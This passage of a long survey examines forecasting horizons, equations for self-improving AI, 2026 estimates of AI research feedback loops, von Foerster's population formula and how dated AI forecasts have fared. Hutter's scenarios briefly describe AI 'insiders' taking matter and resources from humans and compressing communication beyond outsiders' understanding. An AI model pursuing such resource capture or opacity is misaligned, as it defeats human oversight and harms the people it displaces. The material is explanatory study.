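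Under the same assumption, a sudden speed-up could still look like a wall to people approaching it. Suppose that change becomes ten times faster on 1 January 2040. On 1 January 2035 the forecaster can see five units ahead, which takes her exactly to the speed-up. Five years later, on the day of the speed-up, she can see six months ahead, to about 1 July 2040. The latest date she can see has advanced by only six months in those five years, and during that time she might well conclude that nobody will ever see past 2040. After the speed-up, though, the limit moves forward as steadily as it did before 2035, so on 1 January 2041 she can see to about July 2041. The wall that Vinge's science-fiction writers felt could be a similar temporary effect.

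The assumption is crude because society has no single rate of change. A pregnancy lasts nine months however quickly software improves, and a country with a fixed electoral calendar will hold its next election on schedule unless somebody changes the law. Forecasts about such things might keep their present horizon while forecasts about the job market lost most of theirs. Faster research might also improve forecasting methods, which would raise C.

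A short forecasting horizon does the most harm when decisions are slow to take effect. If a power station took five years to plan and build, people who could forecast only six months ahead would have to choose its site with hardly any idea of who would need the electricity. A six-month horizon might be good enough if they could plan and build the station in six months.

Popper's own advice faces the same difficulty. Because nobody can plan for discoveries that nobody has made, he recommended piecemeal social engineering, in which a government pursues one specific goal at a time, looks for unintended effects and corrects them. This doesn't require long-range forecasts, but it does require time to observe the effects. If a reform takes two years to show its effects and society changes completely every six months, the government will be correcting a policy for conditions that no longer exist.

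### How far ahead people can forecast now

The claim that nobody can forecast society after superintelligence is interesting only if people can forecast society before it. McDonough thinks economists can predict the effect of a well-defined stimulus over the next few years with some confidence, but not ten years ahead, and certainly not fifty. This is an impression, whereas the psychologist Philip Tetlock measured the accuracy of such forecasts.

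Between 1984 and 2003 Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. A typical question had three possible answers, such as a country's defence spending rising, falling or staying about the same. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the average expert did roughly as well as someone who gave every answer the same probability. Simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, did better than the experts, so by that standard the average expert had no prediction horizon.

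In *Superforecasting* (2015), written with the journalist Dan Gardner, Tetlock objected to many readers' conclusion that political forecasting is worthless. The average had hidden real differences between experts, and those who drew on many ideas and doubted themselves were more accurate than those who fitted everything to one big idea. Accuracy also fell as forecasts looked further ahead, approaching chance at about five years. Tetlock knew of no evidence that anyone could forecast politics or economics ten years ahead, apart from the very obvious and the occasional lucky hit.

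He had also found people who were much better at short-range forecasts. From 2011 to 2015, his Good Judgment Project competed in a forecasting tournament funded by an American intelligence research agency. Thousands of volunteers answered about 500 questions, mostly about events less than a year away. The top 2% became known as superforecasters. They were more accurate 300 days before an event than the other volunteers were at 100 days. The tournament was too short to show whether they could also beat the five-year limit.

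In 2023, Tetlock and colleagues checked forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat non-specialists at forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at forecasting which borders would change. The researchers had deliberately chosen things that change slowly, so their result loosens the five-year limit but does not remove it. The result also fits the speed argument fairly well, since forecasts stayed accurate longest where little changed.

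Forecasts of AI progress are a harder test because they try to predict discoveries, which Popper thought was impossible. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, held a tournament for 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, some of them specialists in AI. The institute scored the short-range questions in 2025. One was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July. On average, the superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across four questions about AI's performance on tests, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, and the experts 24.6%.

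So people with an excellent record on politics did badly on AI only three years ahead. Because the four questions concerned one fast-moving field, they were not independent tests, and anyone who underestimated the general trend was likely to miss all of them. The participants also erred consistently in one direction. They could describe the achievement but expected it too late, which is a different failure from not foreseeing it at all. A forecaster who knows that her estimates run late can make them earlier, although she may overcorrect.

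These results show that people already forecast poorly. Nobody today can say who will govern France in 2050, so being equally unable to say it after superintelligence would be nothing new. The claim that superintelligence would make the future unpredictable therefore requires a sharp drop in how far ahead people can forecast, for instance from several years to several weeks.

### Whose horizon?

Tetlock's volunteers had different horizons although they answered the same questions. Alexander Chislenko, one of the commentators in Hanson's 1998 collection on Vinge, thought the word "singularity" hid such differences. He pointed out that every prediction has an observer who estimates certain quantities for a certain time ahead. He preferred "Concept Horizon" because it refers to an observer. It also allows for many points of entry, since people can lose track of events at different times and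 in different subjects.

Chislenko thought that most people had already passed that point, because they had no useful model of how technology and society were changing together. A future full of more intelligent machines would confuse them about as much as the present did. But he expected that large research groups might come to predict the whole system better than anyone before them. His horizon therefore varies from person to person. Since the unpredictability claim is about everybody, public confusion is no evidence for it if one well-equipped institute can still forecast accurately.

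Michael Lorrey took the idea further that September, in a mailing-list discussion of Vinge's reply to his critics. He described the singularity as the horizon of a person's vision of the future. As people approached it, their intelligence would increase and they could imagine more, so he concluded that nobody will ever reach it. In a message headed *Re: Singularity: Vinge responds*, den Otter (1998) answered that if the singularity means the emergence of superintelligence, it will be a real event at a fixed time, perhaps 30 years away.

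They were talking about different things, and both can be right. The date on which someone switches on the first superintelligence is the same for everyone, but the limit of foresight moves with the observer, like a horizon, so no one ever reaches it. Lorrey's optimism, however, like Moravec's, depends on people's minds improving along with events. Den Otter doubted that past differences between people were a good comparison, since everyone alive shares the basic traits of one species and a superintelligence would be more like an alien form of life.

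In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter imagined a society of software minds living in a virtual world on ever faster computers. He worked out what a singularity would look like to these "insiders" and to "outsiders", the ordinary people watching from the real world.

If the computers speed up the insiders and their virtual surroundings equally, the only change the insiders notice is that the outside world seems to slow down. In the earlier example, suppose the virtual society runs ten times faster than ours and an insider can forecast its affairs five years ahead by her own clock. The speedup hasn't shortened how far ahead she can forecast, but those five years take six months on an outsider's calendar, so her long-range forecast is short-range for the outsider.

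Hutter noticed that this reverses the usual black-hole comparison, in which the distant observer would wait for ever. If the insiders' speed grew hyperbolically, their endless future would fit into a finite time for the outsiders. He did not expect this to happen literally, since the laws of physics probably rule out infinite computation in a finite time.

The outsiders could follow the insiders for a while by recording them and playing the recording in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind. At a thousand times human speed, one day of virtual life would take nearly three years to watch. Eventually the outsiders' equipment could not record enough detail, and they would have only coarse statistics about a physical process they no longer recognised as a society. Hutter thought they would then be unable to tell whether intelligence was still increasing. He concluded that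 an intelligence explosion might be unobservable to insiders and outsiders alike.

Hutter used a result from information theory to argue that the outsiders would not understand the insiders. The insiders would have good reasons to compress their information, and perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. The argument holds only if the outsiders don't know how to decompress the information. Compressed files on ordinary computers also look like noise, and people open them every day. Hutter allowed that insiders might choose to send information to the outsiders at a rate a human brain can take in, but he expected intelligent conversation to soon become impossible.

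Watching a recording of the insiders in slow motion would work better if intelligence had an upper limit. In noughts and crosses, no one can play better than a perfect player, and a faster computer only plays the same perfect game sooner. If human intelligence were already close to a general limit of this kind, outsiders could understand the recording, as long as they had the technology to make it. Hutter considered this unlikely but could not rule it out.

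All of this assumes an "inward explosion", in which a fixed amount of matter becomes ever more efficient computers. Hutter also described an "outward explosion", in which the insiders turn more and more matter into computers. The outsiders would soon be competing with them for resources, and would lose. They might flee for a time, but the virtual world could in theory expand at close to the speed of light and would then overtake them. The outsiders would understand the insiders no better than in an inward explosion, but they could forecast the most important fact about their own future, which is that they would lose this competition.

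## Growth models of self-improving AI

Good and Vinge described in words how machines might improve machines ever faster. Since the 1980s, computer scientists and economists have written the process as equations. Writing an equation requires specifying what grows and what makes it grow, so readers can work out which assumptions lead to an intelligence explosion and check some of them against data.

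### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

One simple model is

dx/dt = k·x^(1+a).

Here x is the capability of AI systems, dx/dt is how fast it grows, and k is a constant that sets the pace. Capability appears on both sides because more capable systems do more of the work of improving AI. The number a determines whether improvement gets easier or harder as capability grows. If a is 0, capability grows by the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth. If a is positive, the percentage rises with capability, so growth is hyperbolic and x reaches infinity at a finite date in the formula. If a is negative, the percentage falls as capability grows, but capability still increases.

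Suppose that x is 1 at the start and k is 0.02 a year, so that growth begins at 2% a year in every case:

| Year | a = −0.5 | a = 0 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 40 | 1.96 | 2.23 | 5 |
| 49 | 2.22 | 2.66 | 50 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.72 | no finite value |

Hyperbolic and exponential growth look alike for a long time. By year 25, hyperbolic growth has doubled capability and exponential growth has raised it by 65%, a difference that rough measurements might not detect. Even when a is positive, the infinity may be far off. The formula reaches it after 1/(a·k) years, which is 50 years if a is 1 but 500 years if a is 0.1. With a at 0.1, capability in year 50 is 2.87, hardly more than under exponential growth.

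The economist Kendiukhov combined the two kinds of growth in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020). In his model, people design AI at first, and its capability grows exponentially. Once AI matches its designers, it takes over the design work, and growth becomes hyperbolic. His example assumes that processor speeds double every 18 months and that a human brain is 100 times as powerful as current machines. AI then catches up in about ten years, and the formula gives infinite capability about two years later.

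Kendiukhov admits that processor speed is a poor measure of intelligence. In his model, the exponential trend before the handover is compatible with any value of the parameter *a* afterwards, so a steady trend today is little evidence for or against a later explosion. He suggests looking for growth that begins to exceed the exponential trend before AI has fully taken over the research.

Whether growth looks exponential also depends on the scale. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, points out that exponential growth in intelligence would appear as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. In many recent models, x stands for efficiency rather than intelligence, meaning how little computing power an AI system needs to reach a given level of performance. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that such models describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour.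 In Vinge's terms, they cover weak superhumanity but not strong superhumanity.

### The speed-doubling series

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published an early mathematical model of an intelligence explosion in 1985, and Yudkowsky popularised a simple version of the idea in 1996. Suppose computers double in speed every two years while people do the research, and AI systems then take over. Once the computers are twice as fast, the AI researchers running on them are too, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months, then three, and so on. The total time is

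2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years.

After ten doublings, the computers are 1,024 times as fast and less than two days of the four years remain. The series has infinitely many more doublings in that remaining time, although each still takes the AI systems two years of work by their own clock.

Solomonoff's full model also included money. In Sandberg's account, AI systems join a fixed number of human computer scientists, and annual spending determines how fast the AI workforce grows. If initial spending is enough to add AI labour equal to the whole human community in a year, the formula reaches infinity after about four and a half years. With a tenth of the money it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half. These times are measured from when machines reach roughly human ability, so the model can't give a calendar date by itself.

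The simple series is weak because it requires each step to be faster than the last, without limit. The twenty-first doubling would take one minute, during which the AI systems would have to design new chips, manufacture them and start running on them. Ord calls the time for one cycle of such a feedback loop the generation time, and he shows that much depends on it.

If nobody can produce a new generation of chips in less than three months, the steps last 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 years and so on. After four years, when the original series reaches infinity, the computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. After five years they are 512 times as fast. Growth is still very fast, but from the fourth step on it is exponential.

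Larger improvements don't make capability infinite in a finite time if every generation takes at least some minimum time. Suppose capability starts at 2 and each generation squares it, giving 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. The percentage gain keeps rising, but capability is still finite after any finite number of steps. Ord proves that a model with separate steps reaches infinity in a finite time only if infinitely many steps fit into that time and the gains add up without limit. Steps lasting 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on fail the first condition, because their total length is infinite.

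Growth can therefore be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. The equation dx/dt = k·x^(1+a) cannot describe such growth, because x becomes infinite for every positive a. Ord thinks that growth which is faster than exponential but always finite becomes the normal case once a model includes separate generations. Kurzweil had also preferred an equation that gives such growth, because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

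### Chalmers's premises and Bostrom's equation

Chalmers gave a more general argument in 2010, which needs neither a doubling time nor an infinity. He used "AI" for a system of human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, a system at least as far beyond the best human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

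1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war or a decision not to build them. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades.

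For the first premise, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine which people could eventually emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without being intelligent itself. For the second, he argued that people will probably create AI by a method they can extend, since programmers can change a program or run it on better hardware. Having children also creates human-level intelligence, but parents can't easily adjust that method to get a mind far beyond their own.

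The third premise depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a system 10% more intelligent than its designer can create one at least 10% more intelligent than itself, the gains compound. Fifty steps of 10% would multiply intelligence by about 117. Smaller gains could still add up to a large increase, but they might also dwindle to nothing.

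Bostrom made a similar idea into an equation in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, people supply most of the effort. After the point Bostrom called the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so the effort grows with the system's intelligence.

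The equation then has the same form as the first model in this section. If effort is proportional to x and recalcitrance is constant, a is 0 and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance instead halves whenever intelligence doubles, a is 1 and growth is hyperbolic. If it doubles whenever intelligence quadruples, a is −0.5 and the percentage growth rate keeps falling.

Bostrom's equation helps organise the debate, but it rules nothing out by itself, because someone can choose a value of recalcitrance to fit any speed of progress. The equation becomes part of a testable theory only when researchers measure effort and recalcitrance separately from the progress they are trying to explain.

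### Objections from diminishing returns

Walsh disputed Chalmers's second premise. He expected AI to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but doubted that it would then pull far ahead of them. A system that learns to prove theorems gets better at proving theorems, but he saw no reason why it should also get better at improving its own learning algorithm. People have the same difficulty, since learning chess is much easier than learning how to learn. He noted in 2016 that every improvement to deep learning up to then had come from human researchers.

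That last point is much weaker now, because AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them and have found some improvements to algorithms by themselves. Walsh's distinction between being good at a task and being able to improve one's own learning still matters, but AI research is now one of the tasks that systems learn. No one yet knows how far they can take that research without people.

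In the 1998 discussion of Vinge, Hanson criticized the idea behind the third premise. He imagined an engineer who repeatedly makes herself 1% smarter. Her intelligence explodes only if each 1% is no harder than the last, but people normally make the easiest improvements first. For example, schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and the benefit of further schooling eventually declines. Similarly, better computers had made chip designers more productive for decades, but chips had not improved any faster because they had also become harder to design.

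David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* supports this with evidence from the same industry. By the 2010s, keeping the density of chips doubling on schedule took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad also argues that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the resources behind it. For example, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in the strength of chess programs.

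Walsh adds that if each gain is half the previous one, the total gain is finite. Good's argument does not rule this out. Walsh also suggests that intelligence may have a limit, which could be close to the human level or far above it. A limit close to the human level would defeat Chalmers's third premise, but a much higher one would leave room for AI++.

Chalmers had anticipated the objection from diminishing returns. He replied that small differences in intelligence can make an enormous difference to what people design. His example was Alan Turing, who designed a computer, whereas an average person designs nothing important. This is weak evidence, because Turing also benefited from his education, his colleagues and working at a time when electronics made computers possible.

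A better reply, made in *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), is that improvements can come faster even if each one takes more work, provided that the amount of work people and machines can do rises faster still. Chip density kept doubling, although each doubling was harder, because the industry kept hiring. Human researchers take decades to raise and train, but a company can copy an AI researcher as soon as it has a computer to run it on.

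The economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation shows when this is enough. Applied to AI, it is

dx/dt = δ·L^λ·x^(1−β).

Here x is the efficiency of AI algorithms, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as efficiency rises. If L stays fixed and β is positive, percentage growth slows, as Hanson and Thorstad would expect.

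But once AI systems do all the research, L is no longer fixed. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing L with a multiple of x gives an equation with x^(1+λ−β), so the number a in the earlier model equals λ − β. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, a is 0.2 and growth accelerates, even though ideas keep getting harder to find. If λ is 0.4 instead, a is −0.1 and growth slows. Showing that diminishing returns exist therefore doesn't settle the matter for either side, because the outcome depends on how strong they are.

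### Experiments, factories and slow institutions

Max More also doubted the step from AI to AI+. He wrote in 1998 that people already have human-level intelligence, but cognitive scientists had not yet used it to make people much more intelligent. He thought machines might take years, decades or even centuries to improve greatly beyond the human level. Chalmers allows decades, so the two disagree only about whether it could take centuries.

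More also thought that waiting for experimental results and depending on people would slow a superintelligence down. Businesses had used computers for decades before they saw clear gains in productivity, because they first had to reorganise their work. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Strictly speaking, this is compatible with Chalmers's conclusion, because AI++ could exist in a world that it had hardly changed. But building AI also takes experiments and factories, so the same delays could slow progress towards AI++.

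The usual reply is that AI can improve through software without most of the factories. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips take years to reach a data centre. They estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's existing computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ.

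A million researchers would still need computers for their experiments. The limited evidence suggests that a software-driven explosion is impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest AI systems. Nobody knows whether they do, because researchers can sometimes use small trials to predict how a method will work at large scale. Training a leading system can also take three months or more. Developers may be able to improve an existing system without retraining it from the start, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much they can improve it this way. In Ord's terms, such delays set a minimum generation time, which prevents growth from becoming infinite in a finite time but still allows it to be very fast.

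Tasks that AI cannot do are another obstacle. If AI systems finish half the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research goes only twice as fast. Automating 90% of the work allows a tenfold gain, and 99% a hundredfold one. This helps explain why better design software never led to explosive progress in chip research, and why AI research might still progress explosively if the human share of the work became very small.

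Recent evidence supports More's point about institutions. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Even if an AI system might design a better data centre in an afternoon, getting permission to build it could take years.

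### Looking for a singularity in economic data

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus looked in economic statistics for signs of an approaching singularity, by which he meant a sharp acceleration of economic growth driven by computing and AI. He mainly asked how easily information technology can replace other inputs, especially human labour. If it can replace them easily enough, productivity should grow faster and faster, and owners of capital, such as machines and software, should receive a rising share of national income.

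Productivity growth had not accelerated in this way, and capital's share of income had risen only slowly. Kendiukhov writes that the tests tend to show that the singularity is not near, and notes that Nordhaus did not distinguish growth that reaches infinity at a finite date from growth that never does.

This is evidence against an economic acceleration already under way in 2015, but weaker evidence about later decades. According to Sandberg, Hanson fitted growth curves to estimates of world output over the past two million years and found that three successive exponential periods, corresponding to hunting, farming and industry, fitted better than one hyperbola. Output doubled about every 224,000 years in the first period, 909 years in the second and 6.3 years in the third, and the changes between periods were fairly abrupt. If growth speeds up in jumps, steady growth before a jump gives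 little warning of it. However, the estimates for early periods are very uncertain, and two past jumps are weak grounds for expecting a third.

An acceleration confined to AI research could also fail to show up in economic data. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. AI systems learn most easily where a computer can check the answer quickly, as in programming and mathematics. They might therefore become far better at AI research while improving slowly at running a hospital. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. That fits Nordhaus's conclusion about the economy, but it provides little evidence about progress inside the laboratories.

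### Estimates of the feedback in 2026

The most direct test is to estimate the strength of the feedback loop. In Jones's model, λ/β measures this strength. Economists call it the returns to research effort, the percentage by which efficiency grows in the long run for each 1% increase in research effort. After full automation, progress accelerates if λ/β is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated it from the history of three subfields of AI research, and their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate what would follow if these values lasted and nothing else held research back. Within about a year and a half of full automation, progress would be ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. They stress that the data are limited and the uncertainty is large. The calculation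 also starts from full automation, which nobody has yet achieved, since people still do part of the research.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration with no further growth in outside inputs, such as human staff and computing power. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. Their calculation follows a single additional point on that index round the loop:

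- The extra capability raises research effort by some percentage, which is the hardest number to measure.
- More research effort makes algorithms more efficient. The paper puts the return at 1, because effort and efficiency have both roughly tripled each year.
- More efficient algorithms raise the score. An increase of 1% in efficiency adds about 0.065 points.

The process sustains itself only if each point leads to at least one more. This requires each point to raise research effort by about 15%, since 15 times 0.065 is roughly 1.

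To estimate the actual figure, the paper compares two Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had found no clear benefit from AI for engineers. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, each point leads to only about 0.6 of another, so the effect fades unless people keep adding researchers and computers. The paper concludes that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

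The 9% figure is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and human labour is only one part of research. Technical workers in another survey the paper cites reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over 16 points would be only about 4% per point.

The 15% threshold is also uncertain and could be too high. If the return to research were 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and a true figure of 9% would exceed it. The 9% is also an average since early 2025, so the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones. The best reading of these numbers is that the loop is too weak, but a fairly small change in two of them would reverse that conclusion. Chan and colleagues agree that AI research has not reached the threshold and think it is getting close. They rely on the same calculation, however, so their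 agreement is not independent evidence.

Crossing the threshold would not guarantee that the acceleration lasts. Suppose training an AI system requires two processes that each take ten hours, and AI systems can speed up only one of them. Even if they cut that process to zero hours, training still takes ten hours, so they can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They think spurts are likely, because AI will probably help more with some parts of the research than with others.

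Evidence could count against this model, unlike Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Companies could measure how much each new system adds to research, how fast algorithms improve and how much they spend on people and computers. If the figure rose well above the threshold and progress did not speed up while outside inputs held steady, the model would be wrong or missing something important.

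### What an infinite result means

Like Sandberg, Ord doubts that researchers who use these models expect a literal infinity. They expect the equation to stop matching reality before then, because of physical limits or something else the model omits. Exponential models have the same limitation. Bacteria in a dish may double every 20 minutes for hours and then level off when the food runs out, but the doubling rule is accurate for those hours.

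The date of the infinity is therefore the latest date by which the equation must fail, not a forecast that something infinite will happen that day. In the example with a equal to 1, that date is year 50, but the equation could fail in year 30, when capability is only 2.5, or in the last week of year 49, when capability is above 2,000. The formula does not show which is more likely. Sandberg compares such models to theories of gravity, which are useful despite their infinities.

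A model of how fast AI improves also does not imply that people cannot forecast what society will be like. Kendiukhov writes that AI development close to infinity would make further forecasts impossible, but his equations include only AI capability, human intelligence and time. They have no variables for social conditions, such as wages and laws, or for the skill of forecasters. If his model were correct, anyone could use it to calculate AI capability for any date before the infinity. To conclude that society would be unpredictable, he would need another model that connects AI capability to social change, and a reason why forecasters could not use it.

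## Dated predictions and how they have fared

In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster published a hyperbolic formula for world population in *Science* with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. The formula reaches infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. It has nothing to do with intelligent machines, but it is a good example of a checkable claim because anyone can calculate its value for a given year and compare it with the actual population.

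### A population formula that reached infinity

Biologists usually assume that a population grows more slowly as it becomes crowded. Von Foerster and his co-authors thought people might be an exception. People communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming dangers and might grow at a higher percentage rate. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the authors used 24 estimates of world population covering about 2,000 years. The formula that fitted best was

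N = 179 billion / T^0.99.

N is the number of people, and T is the number of years left until 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026. Because the exponent is close to 1, the population roughly doubles each time T halves. This exponent corresponds to a value of about 1 for *a* in the growth equation of the previous section.

At the start of 2020, T was 6.87 and T^0.99 was about 6.74, so the formula gives 26.6 billion people. The actual population was about 7.8 billion.

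| Start of year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions, approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

For more than thirty years the population was larger than the formula implied. Stuart Umpleby checked the formula in a 1987 paper, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the population was still larger in 1994, about halfway to the date. Soon afterwards it fell below the formula's figure.

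The growth rate had diverged from the formula much earlier. The formula required growth of 0.99/T a year, which is 1.5% in 1960, 2.1% in 1980 and 3.7% in 2000. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s, then fell to about 1.8% in 1980 and 1.3% in 2000. The total stayed ahead of the formula only because of rapid growth before 1980, so checking the total alone in 1987 would not have revealed the slowdown.

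*Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), a Hungarian news report from Origo, explains that the population had grown because medicine, hygiene and better food kept more children alive, not because people were having more of them. Families had fewer children as child deaths fell and as contraception and city life spread. The birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, and the United Nations projects that the population will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084. *End of the world in 2026?*, a commentary on the model from mokslasplius.lt, instead attributes the model's error to the lack of any limit on resources in its formula. That explanation seems weaker, because growth slowed while the food supply per person was rising.

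The original paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way, which is valid only if the formula has the right shape. The data did not determine that shape very precisely. The mokslasplius.lt commentary points out that a date around 2100 with an exponent of 1.17 also fits reasonably well, so a close fit to 2,000 years of history was poor evidence for a particular year.

Time (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population. The paper's subtitle made the forecast conditional on the population growing as it had for two millennia, and he and his co-authors recommended roughly halving the birth rate. The date failed as an unconditional prediction, but the conditional prediction was never tested because the population did not keep growing that way. The proposed mechanism, in which more people bring faster growth, has not fitted the facts since the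 1970s.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and nobody did. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If Good meant 60%, his score is 0.6², or 0.36. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, and a sceptic's 10% would have scored 0.01. However, one forecast is not enough to judge a forecaster, since someone who says 60% expects to be wrong four times in ten.

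In 1993, Vinge wrote that he believed greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years, by 2023. He noted the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. So that his own prediction could not keep moving into the future, Vinge added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge was right that superintelligence would not arrive before 2005. His thirty-year forecast failed on any ordinary reading, because in 2023 no system was better than the best people at most intellectual work. His 2030 limit has not yet passed. If Musk is right that superintelligence arrived in November 2026, it came within Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030, but few people have accepted that claim and Musk didn't offer a way to test it.

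Vinge's forecast has a similar problem, because he never specified what a machine must do to count as greater than human. His routes to the Singularity also included teams of people and computers, so judges in 2030 could disagree about whether such a team had already met the condition, depending on how strictly they read it. "Surprised" is also vague. It suggests that he thought arrival after 2030 was unlikely, with a probability of perhaps 10%, but he did not give a number.

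Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045. The earlier date is much easier to check because he made a bet on it. In 2002, he and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor staked $20,000 on whether a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. Under their rules, three judges hold two-hour typed conversations with the machine and with three people. To pass, the machine must fool at least two of the judges and do well when they rank the candidates by how human they seem.

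Chatbots have already passed as human in conversations of a few minutes, but fooling a judge who has two hours and is trying to catch the machine is much harder. Kurzweil's bet is still open. If he wins, it will show that a machine can imitate a person in conversation, but not that it can do everything a person can.

Kurzweil's 2045 forecast is harder to score, because there is no agreed way to measure the millionfold increase in intelligence that he expects. It would fail if hardly anyone had merged with a machine by then, but it's unclear what would count as success.

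### How accurate have AI timelines been?

Platt's complaint had some basis. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. They could not do so in 1985. In the late 1950s he and Allen Newell had also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took about forty.

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated forecasts of human-level AI going back to 1950. More than a third predicted that it would arrive 15 to 25 years after the forecast was made, and experts' forecasts did not clearly differ from those of amateurs. This suggests that many forecasters chose dates soon enough to interest people but too far off for the forecast to be proved wrong soon.

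Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so every forecast in the collection with an earlier date had to be wrong, and none could yet have been right. Critics sometimes infer from these failures that today's forecasts will fail too. The failures are good reason to distrust confident dates, but they don't show how far away the event is now. On narrower achievements, forecasters have recently underestimated progress, as the superforecasters did with the mathematics gold medal of 2025.

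Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, compared with 2060 in the previous year's survey. When the researchers were asked about the automation of every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. The two questions are not identical, but machines that did every task better and more cheaply could presumably do nearly every job, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain except by the wording.

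In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's authors, 2027 was Kokotajlo's single most likely year for the intelligence explosion, but his median had already moved to 2028. Other members of the team had later medians. The post's author suggested treating the scenario as roughly 80th percentile for speed, so 2027 was not the group's central estimate.

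The forecasts then moved back and forth:

- In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had.
- In January 2026, the group was expecting it in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026).
- In April, as Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported, Kokotajlo's own median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.
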